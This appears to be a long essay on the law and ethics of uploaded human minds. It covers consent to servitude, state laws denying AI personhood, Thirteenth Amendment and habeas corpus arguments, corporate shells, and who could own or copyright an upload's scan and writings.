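Under current law, consent does not make slavery legal. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US constitution bans slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in effect made it a crime to take an advance on wages and then quit. California won't enforce a contract for personal services against an employee for more than seven years. In 1944, the actress Olivia de Havilland won a ruling that this means calendar years, so an upload running 1,000 times faster than a human could be bound for 7,000 years of its own experience. These rules protect human beings, and it is an open question whether a court would extend them to an instance.

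One reason besides Mill's for making some rights inalienable is that people may agree to terrible terms because somebody has made the alternatives worse. Philmore recounts that shortly before the American Civil War, six Southern states passed laws allowing free Black people to become slaves voluntarily. In 1858 North Carolina's legislature passed a bill letting Emily Hooper, a Black citizen of Liberia, return to slavery under her former owner. Southern states were then making life increasingly difficult for free Black residents, and Arkansas ordered them to leave. An instance who must work or be deleted faces a similar choice.

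A ban on self-sale also protects people who never agreed to be sold. If such sales were legal, a kidnapper could claim that his victim had signed. A host with good enough editing tools could even give an uploaded instance a false memory of signing.

According to an older argument, the right to control oneself is inalienable because nobody can hand over her will. A servant who commits a crime on her master's orders is still guilty, because she decided to do it. Precise editing of an uploaded mind might weaken this argument by letting a host take over the will. The law would then have to forbid a transfer of will that was previously impossible.

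### A parent's consent and an earlier self's

Parents can consent to surgery for a baby because somebody has to decide and the baby can't. They are supposed to use this power for the child's benefit, and they lose it when the child grows up. No parent can sell ten years of a child's adult labour. Mill complained that people treated a man's children as if they were literally part of him. He also thought that creating a child who would lack at least the ordinary chances of a desirable life was a crime against that child.

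Ruth's decision likewise creates the instances, so she seems to owe them at least that much. Unlike a parent, she can predict fairly well what they will want, because they will start with her values.

People also make decisions for their own later selves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* lists advance directives among the issues that may depend on identity. In these, people say what medical treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Parfit described a young Russian socialist in the 19th century who expects to inherit large estates. He signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later, he asks for her consent. She may feel that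 only the young man she married could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists.

Ruth could leave similar instructions, telling the company to ignore any instance of her who begs to stop. But the Russian gave away an inheritance, and his older self can still live as he likes. His wife's loyalty would be much less appealing if she had promised to keep him locked in an office.

Parental consent and advance directives are for people who cannot speak for themselves, but an instance of Ruth is a competent adult who can say what she wants within minutes of waking. Ruth's consent might justify starting an instance, since there is nobody else to ask. After that, the company can ask the instance, who may no longer agree even though she remembers agreeing.

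### Choosing minds that will say yes

The company could accept this and run only the instances who still agree after waking. It would then look for people likely to agree, much as Hanson expected lenders to seek people with "pliable values". It could interview thousands of candidates, try different greetings on copies of Ruth, or edit her scan until she wanted the job.

Mill treated a choice as evidence of what is good for the chooser. Accepting a job is good evidence that it suits someone only if they would probably have refused a bad one. Suppose a job would suit half of all candidates, and that when the company asks honestly, 90% of the people it suits say yes, as do 10% of the others. A yes then raises the chance that the job suits someone from 50% to 90%. Interviewing many people and hiring those who agree doesn't weaken this evidence, unless the company looks for people who would agree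 to anything.

Now suppose the company restarts Ruth with up to 20 different greetings and stops when she says yes. If the job doesn't suit her and each greeting has an independent 10% chance of getting a yes, the company has an 88% chance of getting one. After a yes, the chance that the job suits her is only about 53%. If the company edits her so that she would agree to any job, her yes is no evidence that the job suits her, and getting the same answer from 1,000 copies adds none. A refusal from the edited Ruth would be very informative, because she would have said no despite the company's efforts to make that impossible.

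There are good replies to this. Nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that shape their desires, yet people believe a surgeon who says she loves her work, even if her parents raised her to be a surgeon. Ruth might also welcome some edits, such as losing her fear of flying. Consent also matters because it lets adults control their own lives, apart from what it reveals about their welfare. If an edited instance enjoys reviewing contracts, shutting her down for her own good would override the wishes of the only person living that life.

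These are strong reasons to respect an edited instance once she exists, but weaker reasons to let a company create her. The surgeon's parents don't own her earnings, and she can change careers. The company could get better evidence by offering the instance a comfortable life elsewhere and seeing whether she takes it, although thorough editing could make that test unreliable too. It could also show an unedited instance of Ruth what the edited one's life is like and ask whether she would want it.

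### LoadBear's terms

The short story *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* imagines a way to bind copies that relies less on promises. It is written as a software manual from 2040 for LoadBear, the upload of a man whose body went into cold storage in 2028. He wants at least one copy of himself to survive forever, so his running copies have agreed that anyone may download his scan and start more. A host may charge a new copy for his running costs, but must give him a reasonable chance to pay off the debt or else set him free. The host must not torture him, and must let him contact at least one approved outside body, such as the government of Canada.

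A new copy of LoadBear has his memories up to his death, so unlike Ruth's instances, he does not remember agreeing to anything. He learns from an introductory script what the other copies have decided. He cooperates because the host could slow him down or delete him, and because a reputation for keeping his word makes people more willing to run him. If the host breaks the terms, he considers himself free and looks for another server. LoadBear's host therefore has to keep giving him reasons to work, while Ruth's company relies on a signature. The bargain is still very unequal, because the host can switch LoadBear off and he cannot switch off the host.

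LoadBear is also unusually well suited to isolated jobs that would drive other uploads mad, because he likes solitude so much that he met the criteria for schizoid personality disorder. A host who chose him for that reason would be choosing an upload who would fare well in the job as well as being willing to do it.

LoadBear's terms address edited consent by requiring a host to get his permission before editing him, or to have a recognised third party confirm that the edit is necessary. A drunk copy's agreement doesn't count. A host who wants to make LoadBear love them may ask, but he regards doing it without asking as deleting him and replacing him with a different program.

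The manual acknowledges that a host could secretly ignore all these terms. Of the copies started so far, 2,387 are running and another 182 have missed their scheduled check-ins. The terms are less generous to minds that are no longer LoadBear. If someone uses his brain data to build a mind too different to count as him, the manual classes it as a derivative work, and a LoadBear holds the copyright.

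## Would a court today treat an upload as a person?

Suppose one of Ruth's instances refuses to review another contract, and her host won't let her stop. Ruth's daughter asks a judge to order the host to release her. The host's lawyer replies that only a legal person can hold rights, and Ruth's instance is a computer program. No court has ruled on an upload, since none has existed, but in the United States today the host would very probably win. American judges generally take words such as "individual" to mean a human being, and four states have passed laws that exclude artificial intelligence from personhood.

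### Four state laws applied to an upload

| State | Excluded from personhood | What the exclusion governs |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho (2022) | Environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects | Any grant of personhood in the state |
| North Dakota (2023) | Environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects | The meaning of "person" in the state's statutes |
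| Utah (2024) | Artificial intelligence, inanimate objects and nine other categories, including plants, land and weather | What courts, the legislature and local governments may grant or recognise |
| Tennessee (2026) | Artificial intelligence, computer algorithms, software programs, computer hardware, any type of machine | The meaning of "person" in the state's statutes |

None of these laws mentions uploads. In Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, the outcome would depend largely on whether Ruth's instance is "artificial intelligence", which none of the three laws defines. Her lawyer would argue that only the computer is artificial, because the intelligence developed in a human brain over a lifetime and a firm merely copied it. The host could cite the definition in a defence law that Congress passed in 2018, which includes artificial systems "designed to think or act like a human", a description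 that fits an upload rather well. If the judge still sided with Ruth's lawyer, the host would argue that a program on a server is an inanimate object.

Idaho's wording leaves room for one more argument, because it rules out *granting* personhood to the things on the list (Blomquist, Long and Gladd, *Idaho Legislation*). Ruth's instance could argue that she isn't asking for a grant, since she was a person before the scan and only wants the court to acknowledge that she still is. That argument would not work in Utah, where a court may neither "grant" legal personhood to artificial intelligence nor "recognize" it (Utah Code, *Legal Personhood*, 2024).

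Utah also defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. An upload has no cells or DNA and appears not to meet this definition, but the definition has limited effect because the phrase "human being" occurs only in the last item on Utah's list, "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being". Biologists sort living things into three domains, and a computer program belongs to none of them. The item therefore excludes mushrooms and bacteria but not Ruth's instance, and the host would have to rely on "artificial intelligence" or "inanimate object".

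An upload would face two obstacles in North Dakota. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* defines a person as an individual, an organisation or a government body, and excludes artificial intelligence. The code's *Other general definitions* defines an individual as "a human being", but doesn't define that term. The bill originally dealt with "personhood status", as Idaho's does, but amendments replaced this with a definition of "person" for use in statutes (North Dakota Legislative Assembly, 2023). Judges must apply that definition when they read statutes, but the law doesn't expressly forbid them to find rights elsewhere, such as in the state constitution.

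Tennessee's law would be the hardest for Ruth to escape, because it covers "a software program", which an upload plainly is. Summaries disagree about how far the law goes. Orrick's *Tennessee*, a law firm's guide, says it excludes AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person" as well as "person". That resembles the bill as filed, which also defined a human being as a living member of *Homo sapiens*. But LegiList's *SB 837* records that the Senate rewrote the bill on 6 April 2026 to cover only the word "person". The caption of the enacted law, Public Chapter 781, which the bill tracker FastDemocracy reproduces, is equally narrow, so the definition of a human being was dropped. Ruth's lawyer could look for a Tennessee statute that protects a "human being" or "natural person", though a judge would find it odd to call an upload a "natural person" when the law says it is not a "person".

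No other state appears to have passed such a law since July 2026. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's bill passed the House but stalled in the Senate. A committee approved Missouri's "AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act" 9 to 0 in March, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* records nothing after that. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* reports that an Ohio committee chairman said none of the eight AI bills before him was ready for a vote.

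### Why lawmakers wanted these laws

The sponsors were thinking about chatbots, robots and animals. In Idaho, Representative Tammy Nichols told a House committee about a tree that owned itself, an orangutan with personhood and a robot brothel. Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions candidates who tried to run chatbots for public office and companies that appointed robots as chief executives. A judge looking for the purpose of these laws would find nothing about copying dead people's brains. That might not help Ruth, because American judges often apply a statute's words to cases legislators never imagined. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), for example, the US Supreme Court held that a 1964 ban on sex discrimination at work protects gay and transgender employees.

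Several lawmakers want to stop companies from blaming their software. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing a law to prevent anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, has a similar aim. The aim is sensible, but it is a weak reason to deny personhood to Ruth's instance. Employers already have to pay for most of the harm their employees do at work, even though the employees are persons. A legislature could make hosts responsible for their uploads in the same way.

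Others have religious reasons. Senator Mark Pody, who sponsored Tennessee's law, wanted to separate man-made systems from "God-created life". When someone asked the sponsor of Ohio's bill how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", the belief that humans bear God's image. This belief is harder to apply to uploads. Someone who thinks Ruth's soul left when she died will probably see her instance as a machine imitating her, but someone who thinks God's image lies in reason and conscience could find it in the instance too.

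Maynard also wants to keep people in charge. In the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026), he says AI should assist humans, "not replace human responsibility". Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* quotes him as saying that a man-made tool should have no more rights than a hammer. That comparison doesn't fit uploads, because they are copied from people. But his worry about control applies to uploads as much as to other AI, as Hoel and Aguirre's warning about rights suggests.

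### A law with an expiry date

In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, criticises the exclusion laws. He objects that legislators have permanently settled the question of AI consciousness before scientists have. He doesn't claim that today's AI is conscious, and he agrees that companies shouldn't be able to pass their liability to software. In a survey he cites, 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. None of the laws or bills he examined distinguishes current AI from future AI, and he points out that they include no way to correct them if they turn out to be wrong.

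He proposes two remedies. One is a sunset clause, under which a ban would lapse after ten years unless the legislature renewed it. The other would require the legislature to review the ban if a body such as the US National Academies found that the science of AI's mental states had materially changed. He also fears that officials will treat the question as closed. In 1996 Congress prohibited the Centers for Disease Control from using its money to promote gun control. The law didn't ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96%.

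A legislature can repeal a ban at any time, so Rost's clauses would mainly force it to pay attention. Ten years is too short for uploads, because on the timetable of the neuroscientists surveyed about brain preservation, legislators could renew a ten-year ban nine times out of habit before anyone emulated a human. A review tied to the science of AI might also miss uploads, which could come from brain research while opinions about chatbots stayed the same. The first working emulation of a mouse would be a better trigger, since on the same timetable legislators would then have about sixty years to prepare for human emulation.

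### The challenge to Utah's law

A court could also strike down a ban. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group that seeks legal rights for animals, sued Utah in January 2025 over its ban, H.B. 249. Davis writes in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed* that the person who wrote the law had cited the group's campaign for an elephant named Happy as one reason for it and wanted to "define personhood as a human being".

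In its complaint, the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) accepted that legislators may change the law, but argued that they may not take away judges' power to develop the common law, the rules that courts build up case by case. It said the ban therefore breaches the separation of powers in Utah's constitution. The State of Utah (2025) asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the group lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue, and that it wanted a court to make policy. In reply, the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) conceded that Utah's courts might never grant personhood to anything nonhuman, but said this was very different from forbidding them to do so.

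Rost described the case as still pending in 2026, and no ruling appears to have followed. The post *Utah Court Case Over State Law Regarding "Personhood" for Nonhuman Intelligences* points out that the ban could deny a digital mind the right under state law to sue, have a lawyer or get a speedy trial. If the project won, Ruth's daughter could make her case in Utah, but she would still have to persuade the judge.

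### Is she still Ruth in law?

The simplest argument is that the instance is Ruth, who had rights from birth and never lost them. But a court would start with Ruth's death certificate. Most American states use some version of a model law from around 1980, under which a person is dead once either the heart and lungs or the entire brain have irreversibly stopped working. Ruth's lawyer could argue that her brain's functions haven't stopped irreversibly, since the host's computer now carries them out. Even if a judge accepted this reading, Ruth would still be legally dead because her heart and lungs have stopped for good.

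In 1994 an Ohio court declared Donald Miller dead after he had been missing for years. In 2013 he appeared before the same court and asked it to reverse the ruling. The judge refused, because Ohio law allowed only three years for such a request. Miller had trouble getting official documents, but nobody thought that his legal death allowed someone to own him or kill him. His living body made him a natural person whatever the records showed. An instance has no living body, so it would have to persuade a court to grant it that status.

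A ruling that the instance is Ruth could also cause trouble. If Ruth never died, her daughter might have to give back the inheritance, and the host could hold the instance to the contract Ruth signed before the scan. The instance would then have to argue that such a contract can't bind anyone, which makes the slavery ban more important to her case than continuity.

### The ban on slavery

The Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery, adopted in 1865, has several advantages for an upload. It applies to private hosts, whereas most constitutional rights restrain only the government. It overrides state law, so Tennessee cannot permit slavery by redefining a word in its statutes. Its main clause names only the practices it bans and doesn't mention "persons".

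In *Tilikum v. Sea World* (2012), the animal-rights group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued under this amendment on behalf of five orcas. PETA argued that the orcas were slaves in the ordinary sense of the word because Sea World had captured them, confined them and made them perform. Federal judge Jeffrey Miller dismissed the case. He looked at how people used the words "slavery" and "involuntary servitude" when the amendment was written and concluded that both terms referred only to human beings. He rejected the argument that the amendment should expand with changing moral views, as some other constitutional rights have, because it targeted one specific practice.

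The host would cite *Tilikum*, but the comparison with orcas is incomplete. Unlike an orca, Ruth's instance has human memories, does skilled work that a human slave might have done, and can tell the judge that she wants to stop. In 1873 the Supreme Court also recognised that the amendment reaches beyond the slavery it was written to end, and said the ban would apply to forced labour by Mexican or Chinese workers. Those workers were all human, though, so the decision helps Ruth only if a court already accepts that she is human too.

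History gives her lawyer a stronger argument. Before 1865, Southern states classified enslaved people as property, and the amendment freed them anyway. The amendment would protect nobody if a state could defeat it by classifying people as property, or as software. But her position differs from theirs, because even courts in slave states knew that enslaved people were human and treated them as persons when punishing them. In *United States v. Amy* (1859), Chief Justice Roger Taney upheld an enslaved woman's conviction for stealing a letter from the post, explaining that she was property but also a person who had to obey the law. The host's whole defence would be that Ruth's instance is not a human being.

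If a court applied the amendment to uploads, proving servitude might be fairly easy. In *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), a case about two men with intellectual disabilities who worked without pay on a farm, the Supreme Court held that the criminal ban on involuntary servitude covers work forced by physical restraint or injury, by legal coercion, or by threats of these. A host that locks an instance inside its server and threatens to delete her looks at least as coercive. Almost all the difficulty lies in persuading the court that the ban protects her.

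### What the elephant cases add

Ruth's daughter could also seek a writ of habeas corpus, an order that makes a jailer justify holding someone. In *Nonhuman Rights Project v. Breheny* (2022), New York's highest court ruled five to two that an elephant named Happy could not use this procedure to leave the Bronx Zoo. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve care, but held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings. Colorado's Supreme Court ruled the same way, six to zero, in a case about five elephants. According to ABA Journal's *Animal Law*, the court thought that the case "boils down to whether an elephant is a person" and that its regard for the animals was irrelevant.

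An upload's chances depend largely on why an elephant isn't a person. In 2014 a lower New York court refused to free a chimpanzee named Tommy because chimpanzees cannot take on legal duties or answer for what they do. This reason would favour Ruth's instance, who could pay taxes, keep a promise and understand why a judge was punishing her. But it could also exclude newborn babies, who have no duties either. *Breheny* avoids that problem by basing personhood on being human, which leaves the upload with a much weaker case. Her intelligence wouldn't necessarily help. According to a comment on the post about the Utah case, which cites a paper called "Artificially Intelligent Persons", a few decisions on personhood have considered autonomy but none has yet been based on intelligence.

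The majority in *Breheny* also had a practical objection. Happy's lawyers wanted to move her to a sanctuary, and the judges doubted that habeas corpus was meant for transferring someone from one confinement to another. Releasing Ruth's instance would raise the same problem, because she would stop running unless somebody provided another computer, and the new host would have as much physical power over her as the old one.

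The judges also worried that freeing Happy would throw farming, pet ownership and medical research into doubt. A judge could rule for the only upload in existence without disturbing much, but the same ruling might look reckless if a large industry already depended on uploads. An upload might therefore have a better chance if her case reached court before such an industry developed.

Rowan Wilson, one of the dissenting judges, answered the majority by pointing out that courts had used habeas corpus to help people whom the law treated as having few or no rights, including slaves, married women and children. In *Somerset v. Stewart* (1772), an English court freed James Somerset, an enslaved man whom his owner was holding in chains on a ship bound for Jamaica. Wilson's argument would apply even better to an upload than to an elephant, because an upload could tell the court what she would do with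 her liberty.

### Which kind of person?

A sympathetic judge would still have to decide what kind of person Ruth's instance was. Kamil Muzyka discussed personhood for artificial intelligences and "emulated human entities" in a 2013 article in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. An emulated human raises possibilities that a designed AI does not. A court could treat Ruth's instance as the same natural person who was scanned, as a new natural person, as a juristic person comparable to a company or, if it rejected all of these, as a thing.

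The upload would keep Ruth's citizenship, property and debts if a court treated her as the same natural person, but not if it treated her as a new one. Ordinary rules would also fit her badly as a new person. The Fourteenth Amendment makes citizens of people "born or naturalized in the United States", and she would be neither. She would also be legally a few weeks old, and courts usually let people under 18 back out of contracts, so careful clients would avoid hiring her as a lawyer. A legislature could fix these problems, for instance by giving uploads the age and nationality of the person scanned, but a judge would struggle to do it alone.

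As a juristic person, she would have whatever rights the legislature chose to give her. Whether that is good enough depends partly on what legal personhood is. The American philosopher John Dewey argued in 1926 that "person" means whatever the law makes it mean, so a judge need not look for an essence shared by companies and human beings. On this view, a legislature could make an upload a person tomorrow and reverse that the day after. Others hold that at least some persons exist before any law recognises them, and that a law which ignores them is mistaken. Pody and an upload's lawyer both take this second view and disagree only about which beings qualify.

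Visa Kurki offers a more practical account in *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019). He objects to the textbook definition of a legal person as anything with a right or a duty, because it includes many things that lawyers don't normally call persons, such as animals protected from cruelty. He prefers to treat personhood as a bundle with passive and active parts. The passive parts include protection from violence and from being owned, and a baby has most of them. The active parts include the power to make contracts and responsibility for crimes. An adult human has nearly everything in the bundle, while a company has the active parts but very little protection, since its shareholders own it and may wind it up. The passive and active parts roughly match Hoel and Aguirre's protections and powers, so a court could protect an upload as it protects a baby and decide on the rest later.

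Alexander and Simon, who later proposed the off-switch, reached a different conclusion with Frédéric Pinard in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025). They compare classifying advanced AI as an object, as a "fictional" person like a company, or as a "non-fictional" person like an individual human. The law can cut back or remove a fictional person's rights, but it must respect a non-fictional person's rights, such as life, due process and freedom from slavery, even when doing so is inconvenient. They tentatively favour non-fictional personhood for at least some future systems because they think it would keep the law most coherent in the long run. They think treating AI as an object works well enough for the systems of 2025, and that giving a more advanced system the status of a company would solve some problems but create others.

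The paper's argument is more convincing for a conscious upload than for most AI. Companies can lawfully buy, divide and dissolve other companies. If Ruth's instance had the same legal status as a company, her host could buy, divide or dissolve her and still claim to respect her personhood. If she had the status of an individual, the law would prohibit this. The paper also predicts that hybrids of the three options would fail, which seems too pessimistic. Children and adults with guardians are natural persons who lack some of the usual legal powers, and the law accommodates them, if imperfectly. An upload could have a similar status while people decided how far to trust her.

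### Hiding inside a company

An upload who wasn't legally a person might still be able to control a company, which is. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has described how a computer program could do this without any change in the law. A human sets up a limited liability company, which many US states allow its members to run almost however they like. The founder writes an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever the program decides, and then resigns. The program then controls a company that can still own property, sign contracts and sue.

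Ruth could prepare this before her death. Her company could own a server, sell legal advice and use the income to pay for electricity. The exclusion laws might not prevent it, because the legal person would be the company. Idaho's law expressly preserves the status of companies and other legal entities that the state recognised before July 2022. Utah's list of exclusions doesn't mention corporations.

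Bayern's plan faces technical obstacles. Many states require a limited liability company to close after 90 days without members, and critics doubt that courts would tolerate a company with none. Ruth's daughter could solve this problem by remaining a member, but the arrangement would then depend on her goodwill and that of whoever inherited her share. An ordinary corporation would be no easier, since Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person.

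The company's legal rights would also protect the company rather than Ruth. If a client sued it for bad advice and won more money than it had, the creditors could take its assets, including the server and perhaps the file containing Ruth. An upload that "owned itself" through a company could therefore be sold to pay the company's debts. If someone tortured her, the company could complain only of damage to its property. A host might even use such companies in the way Maynard and Camuel fear, by placing each upload in its own company with hardly any money, collecting the profits through licence fees, and leaving injured customers with nobody they could sue who could pay them.

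### A lawyer for an idol

Indian law offers a better model for representing something that cannot act for itself. Courts there have long treated a Hindu idol as a juristic person that can sue and can own the property worshippers give it. A human manager looks after that property on the idol's behalf. In 2019 the Supreme Court of India awarded the disputed holy site at Ayodhya to the infant god Ram, represented in court by a human "next friend". Idaho and Utah could not give an idol the same status today because it is an inanimate object.

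An older case is closer to Ruth's. In *Mullick v. Mullick* (1925), members of a Calcutta family disagreed about whether one of them could move their idol to his own house when his turn came to worship it. The Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for British India, held that the idol was not mere movable property and that its own wishes about where it stayed deserved respect. Because everyone in the family had an interest in the outcome, the court ordered that a disinterested person represent the idol.

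A judge could borrow that solution without first deciding whether an upload is conscious. If the host wanted to move Ruth's instance to another country, and her daughter wanted to move her to a server at home, someone with no stake in Ruth's wages or inheritance could speak for her. The comparison is limited because Indian courts personify idols to carry out the religious purposes of the people who endowed them, and in the Ayodhya case the Supreme Court refused to treat the land itself as a person. Ruth's representative could also ask her what she wants, if the host let them talk, whereas an idol's representative has to infer its wishes from scripture and custom.

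## If an upload is not a person, who owns it?

Suppose the company that stores Ruth's scan goes bankrupt. It holds 500 scans, all of people who have died, and owes its creditors $80 million. A staffing firm offers to buy the scans and put all 500 people to work. The trustee, whose job is to raise money for the creditors, wants to accept. An American court today would probably treat Ruth's upload as a thing, but the trustee would still have to work out what the company owned. An upload has several layers that may belong to different people, and one layer, the information in the scan, may not belong to anybody.

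### What the trustee has to sell

| Layer | Who probably holds it | What the trustee could sell |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | The company, its lender or a data centre | Whatever the company owns, once the lender has taken its share |
| Stored file | Whoever owns the disks, unless the contract reserves rights for the customer | The disks with the files on them |
| Emulation software | Its developer | The company's licence, usually only if the developer agrees |
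| Scan as information | Possibly nobody | Access to it, and any rights in it as a trade secret |
| Customer contract | The company and the customer, who each have rights against the other | The company's side of the bargain, including its duties |

The servers are ordinary goods, so a lender with a claim on them can seize and sell them, and the new owner has no general duty to keep running whatever is on them. At two petabytes each, in line with the earlier estimate for a modelled human brain, 500 scans would fill a million terabytes. The cheapest cloud archives charge roughly a dollar per terabyte a month, so storage alone would cost about $1 million a month. American law lets a trustee abandon property that is a burden to the creditors. Ruth's scan could therefore be lost because nobody paid to store it, without anyone deciding to delete her.

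The staffing firm would also need a program that can run the scans. The developer owns the copyright in that program, and American courts generally don't let a bankrupt company transfer an ordinary software licence without the copyright owner's consent. The developer could therefore block the sale or charge for its consent. This power would last only until somebody wrote a compatible program, which is usually lawful because copyright protects a program's code, not its function.

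The contract could matter more than any of this. When a furniture warehouse goes bankrupt, its creditors can't sell the customers' sofas, because the warehouse never owned them. When cryptocurrency firms have failed, who owned the customers' coins has depended on the terms the customers accepted. In 2023 a New York judge ruled that about $4.2 billion in interest-paying accounts belonged to the bankrupt lender Celsius, because customers had accepted terms that transferred ownership to it. In New Zealand, a judge held in 2020 that the failed exchange Cryptopia had kept its customers' coins on trust for them, so the creditors could not have them. If Ruth's contract made the company only a custodian, her daughter would want to rely on the New Zealand case. But a trust needs property to hold, and it is doubtful whether a scan is property.

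### Can anyone own information?

Low, Wan and Wu point out in *The Future of Machines* that most legal systems, including the common law, do not recognise property rights in information. Information is "non-rivalrous", meaning one person can use it without leaving less for others. If the staffing firm copied Ruth's scan, the company would still have it. They think people who claim to own their data are using ownership as a metaphor for control. They consider the loss of control a real problem but think property law is the wrong remedy.

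English courts have declined to treat information like physical property. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), the court held that a student who got hold of an exam paper before the exam could not be guilty of stealing the information in it. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a firm that managed a publisher's subscriber list refused to hand it over until the publisher paid its fees. A repairer can keep a car until the owner pays, but the Court of Appeal held that nobody can possess a database as they can possess a car.

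English law traditionally divided personal property into "things in possession", such as cars, and "things in action", such as debts, which a person can enforce only by going to court. Cryptocurrency fits neither category. Under the UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, a thing, including a digital or electronic thing, "is not prevented from being the object of personal property rights merely because" it belongs to neither category. The Act came into force on 2 December 2025 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The Law Commission, the official body whose draft Parliament closely followed, explains in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* that the courts must work out what belongs in the new third category and what rights come with it.

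The Act therefore removes one objection to owning a digital thing but doesn't turn every file into property. Ledger Insights' *England enacts law recognizing digital assets as property* notes that some digital assets will fall outside the new category. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide, *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, lists exclusive control, permanence and rivalrousness among the qualities that matter. A bitcoin is rivalrous because someone who has spent it no longer has it. Ruth's scan probably fails the test, since anyone with access can make a perfect copy and leave the original in place.

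The company might get round this by sealing the only copy in hardware that can move the file but never duplicate it. A court would then have better reason to treat the scan as property. The hardware would keep Ruth from being copied into 1,000 workers, but it would also strengthen somebody's claim to own the only copy.

Her daughter might even want the scan to be property. SHMA's *Property (Digital Assets) Act 2025 explained* lists theft, loans, trusts, insolvency and inheritance among the matters that can depend on whether something is property. If the scan is property and the company held it on trust for the family, the creditors can't take it. If it is only information, the daughter may have only the company's broken promise to rely on. American bankruptcy courts regularly let companies sell customer lists and other data as business assets, without dwelling on whether information is property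 in some deeper sense.

### Does copyright cover a brain?

In an online discussion of uploading, one writer expected copyright to govern uploads, because legal systems usually extend old rules to new situations. Another replied that copyright covers creative works a person has authored, and an uploaded person is not such a work. The second writer agreed that modifications to an upload might be different, but thought something like patent law would suit those better.

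The second writer is almost certainly right about the scan itself. American copyright law protects "original works of authorship", and a scan is supposed to contain nothing original. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect an alphabetical telephone directory because hard work doesn't earn a copyright without some creativity. *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008) is even closer to Ruth's case. Meshwerks had measured Toyota's cars and spent 80 to 100 hours on each digital model, but a federal appeals court held that the company had no copyright in the models because it had tried to copy the cars exactly. On that reasoning, the more faithful a scan of Ruth's brain is, the weaker a company's claim to copyright in it.

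A scan of Ruth's brain might still contain a work protected by copyright. American copyright begins when an author, or someone with her authority, records a work in a lasting form, even one that only a machine can read. If Ruth had composed a poem and never written it down, a scan she authorised could arguably be its first copy, and the copyright would belong to her and later to her heirs. This is theoretical for now, because nobody yet knows how to find a poem in a scan.

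Britain and the EU also have a database right, which protects for 15 years a substantial investment in collecting or checking data, even if the work involved no creativity. It covers collections of separate items that users can look up one by one. The company's collection of 500 scans might qualify. A single scan is more doubtful, because the data on one synapse means very little without the data on the others.

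Patents would help the company less. In *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that nobody can patent a natural stretch of human DNA merely by isolating it, and Ruth's neural wiring is also natural. The company could patent a new method of scanning or emulation and stop others from using it for about 20 years. That patent might give the company some power over every upload made or run by that method, but not ownership of Ruth's upload.

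Trade secret law is a better fit. In the US it protects information that is valuable because others don't have it, as long as the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Rivals are normally free to discover the same secret through their own research. They couldn't recreate Ruth's scan that way because the scanning destroyed her brain, so anyone with a copy must have got it, directly or indirectly, from the company. But protection ends once the secret becomes generally known. If Ruth's scan spread as widely as MMAcevedo does in *Lena*, the company would have little secrecy left to protect.

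The scan also contains other people's secrets. Ruth remembers what her clients were willing to accept in negotiations, and that confidential information belongs to them. If the staffing firm hired her out to a client's competitor, the client could sue, no matter who owned the disks.

### Who would own what an upload writes?

Suppose one of Ruth's instances writes a popular guide to contract law while the company is looking for a buyer. In the United States, the guide might have no copyright owner. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and named an AI system he had built as its author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author (Millett, 2025). The Supreme Court refused without comment on 2 March 2026 to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial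 intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The justices could still consider the question in a later case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*, 2026).

If Ruth's instance isn't human, anyone who bought her guide could reprint it. Calling her an employee wouldn't help the company. When staff write something at work, the law normally treats their employer as its author, but Reed Smith's *DC Circuit Affirms AI Cannot Be Author Under Copyright Act* reports that the court rejected Thaler's version of that argument too, because even a work made for hire needs a human author. Horizen, the company in the series *Upload* that claims everything its residents create, might therefore own very little. It could make its customers promise not to copy the works, but that contract wouldn't bind anyone who hadn't agreed to it.

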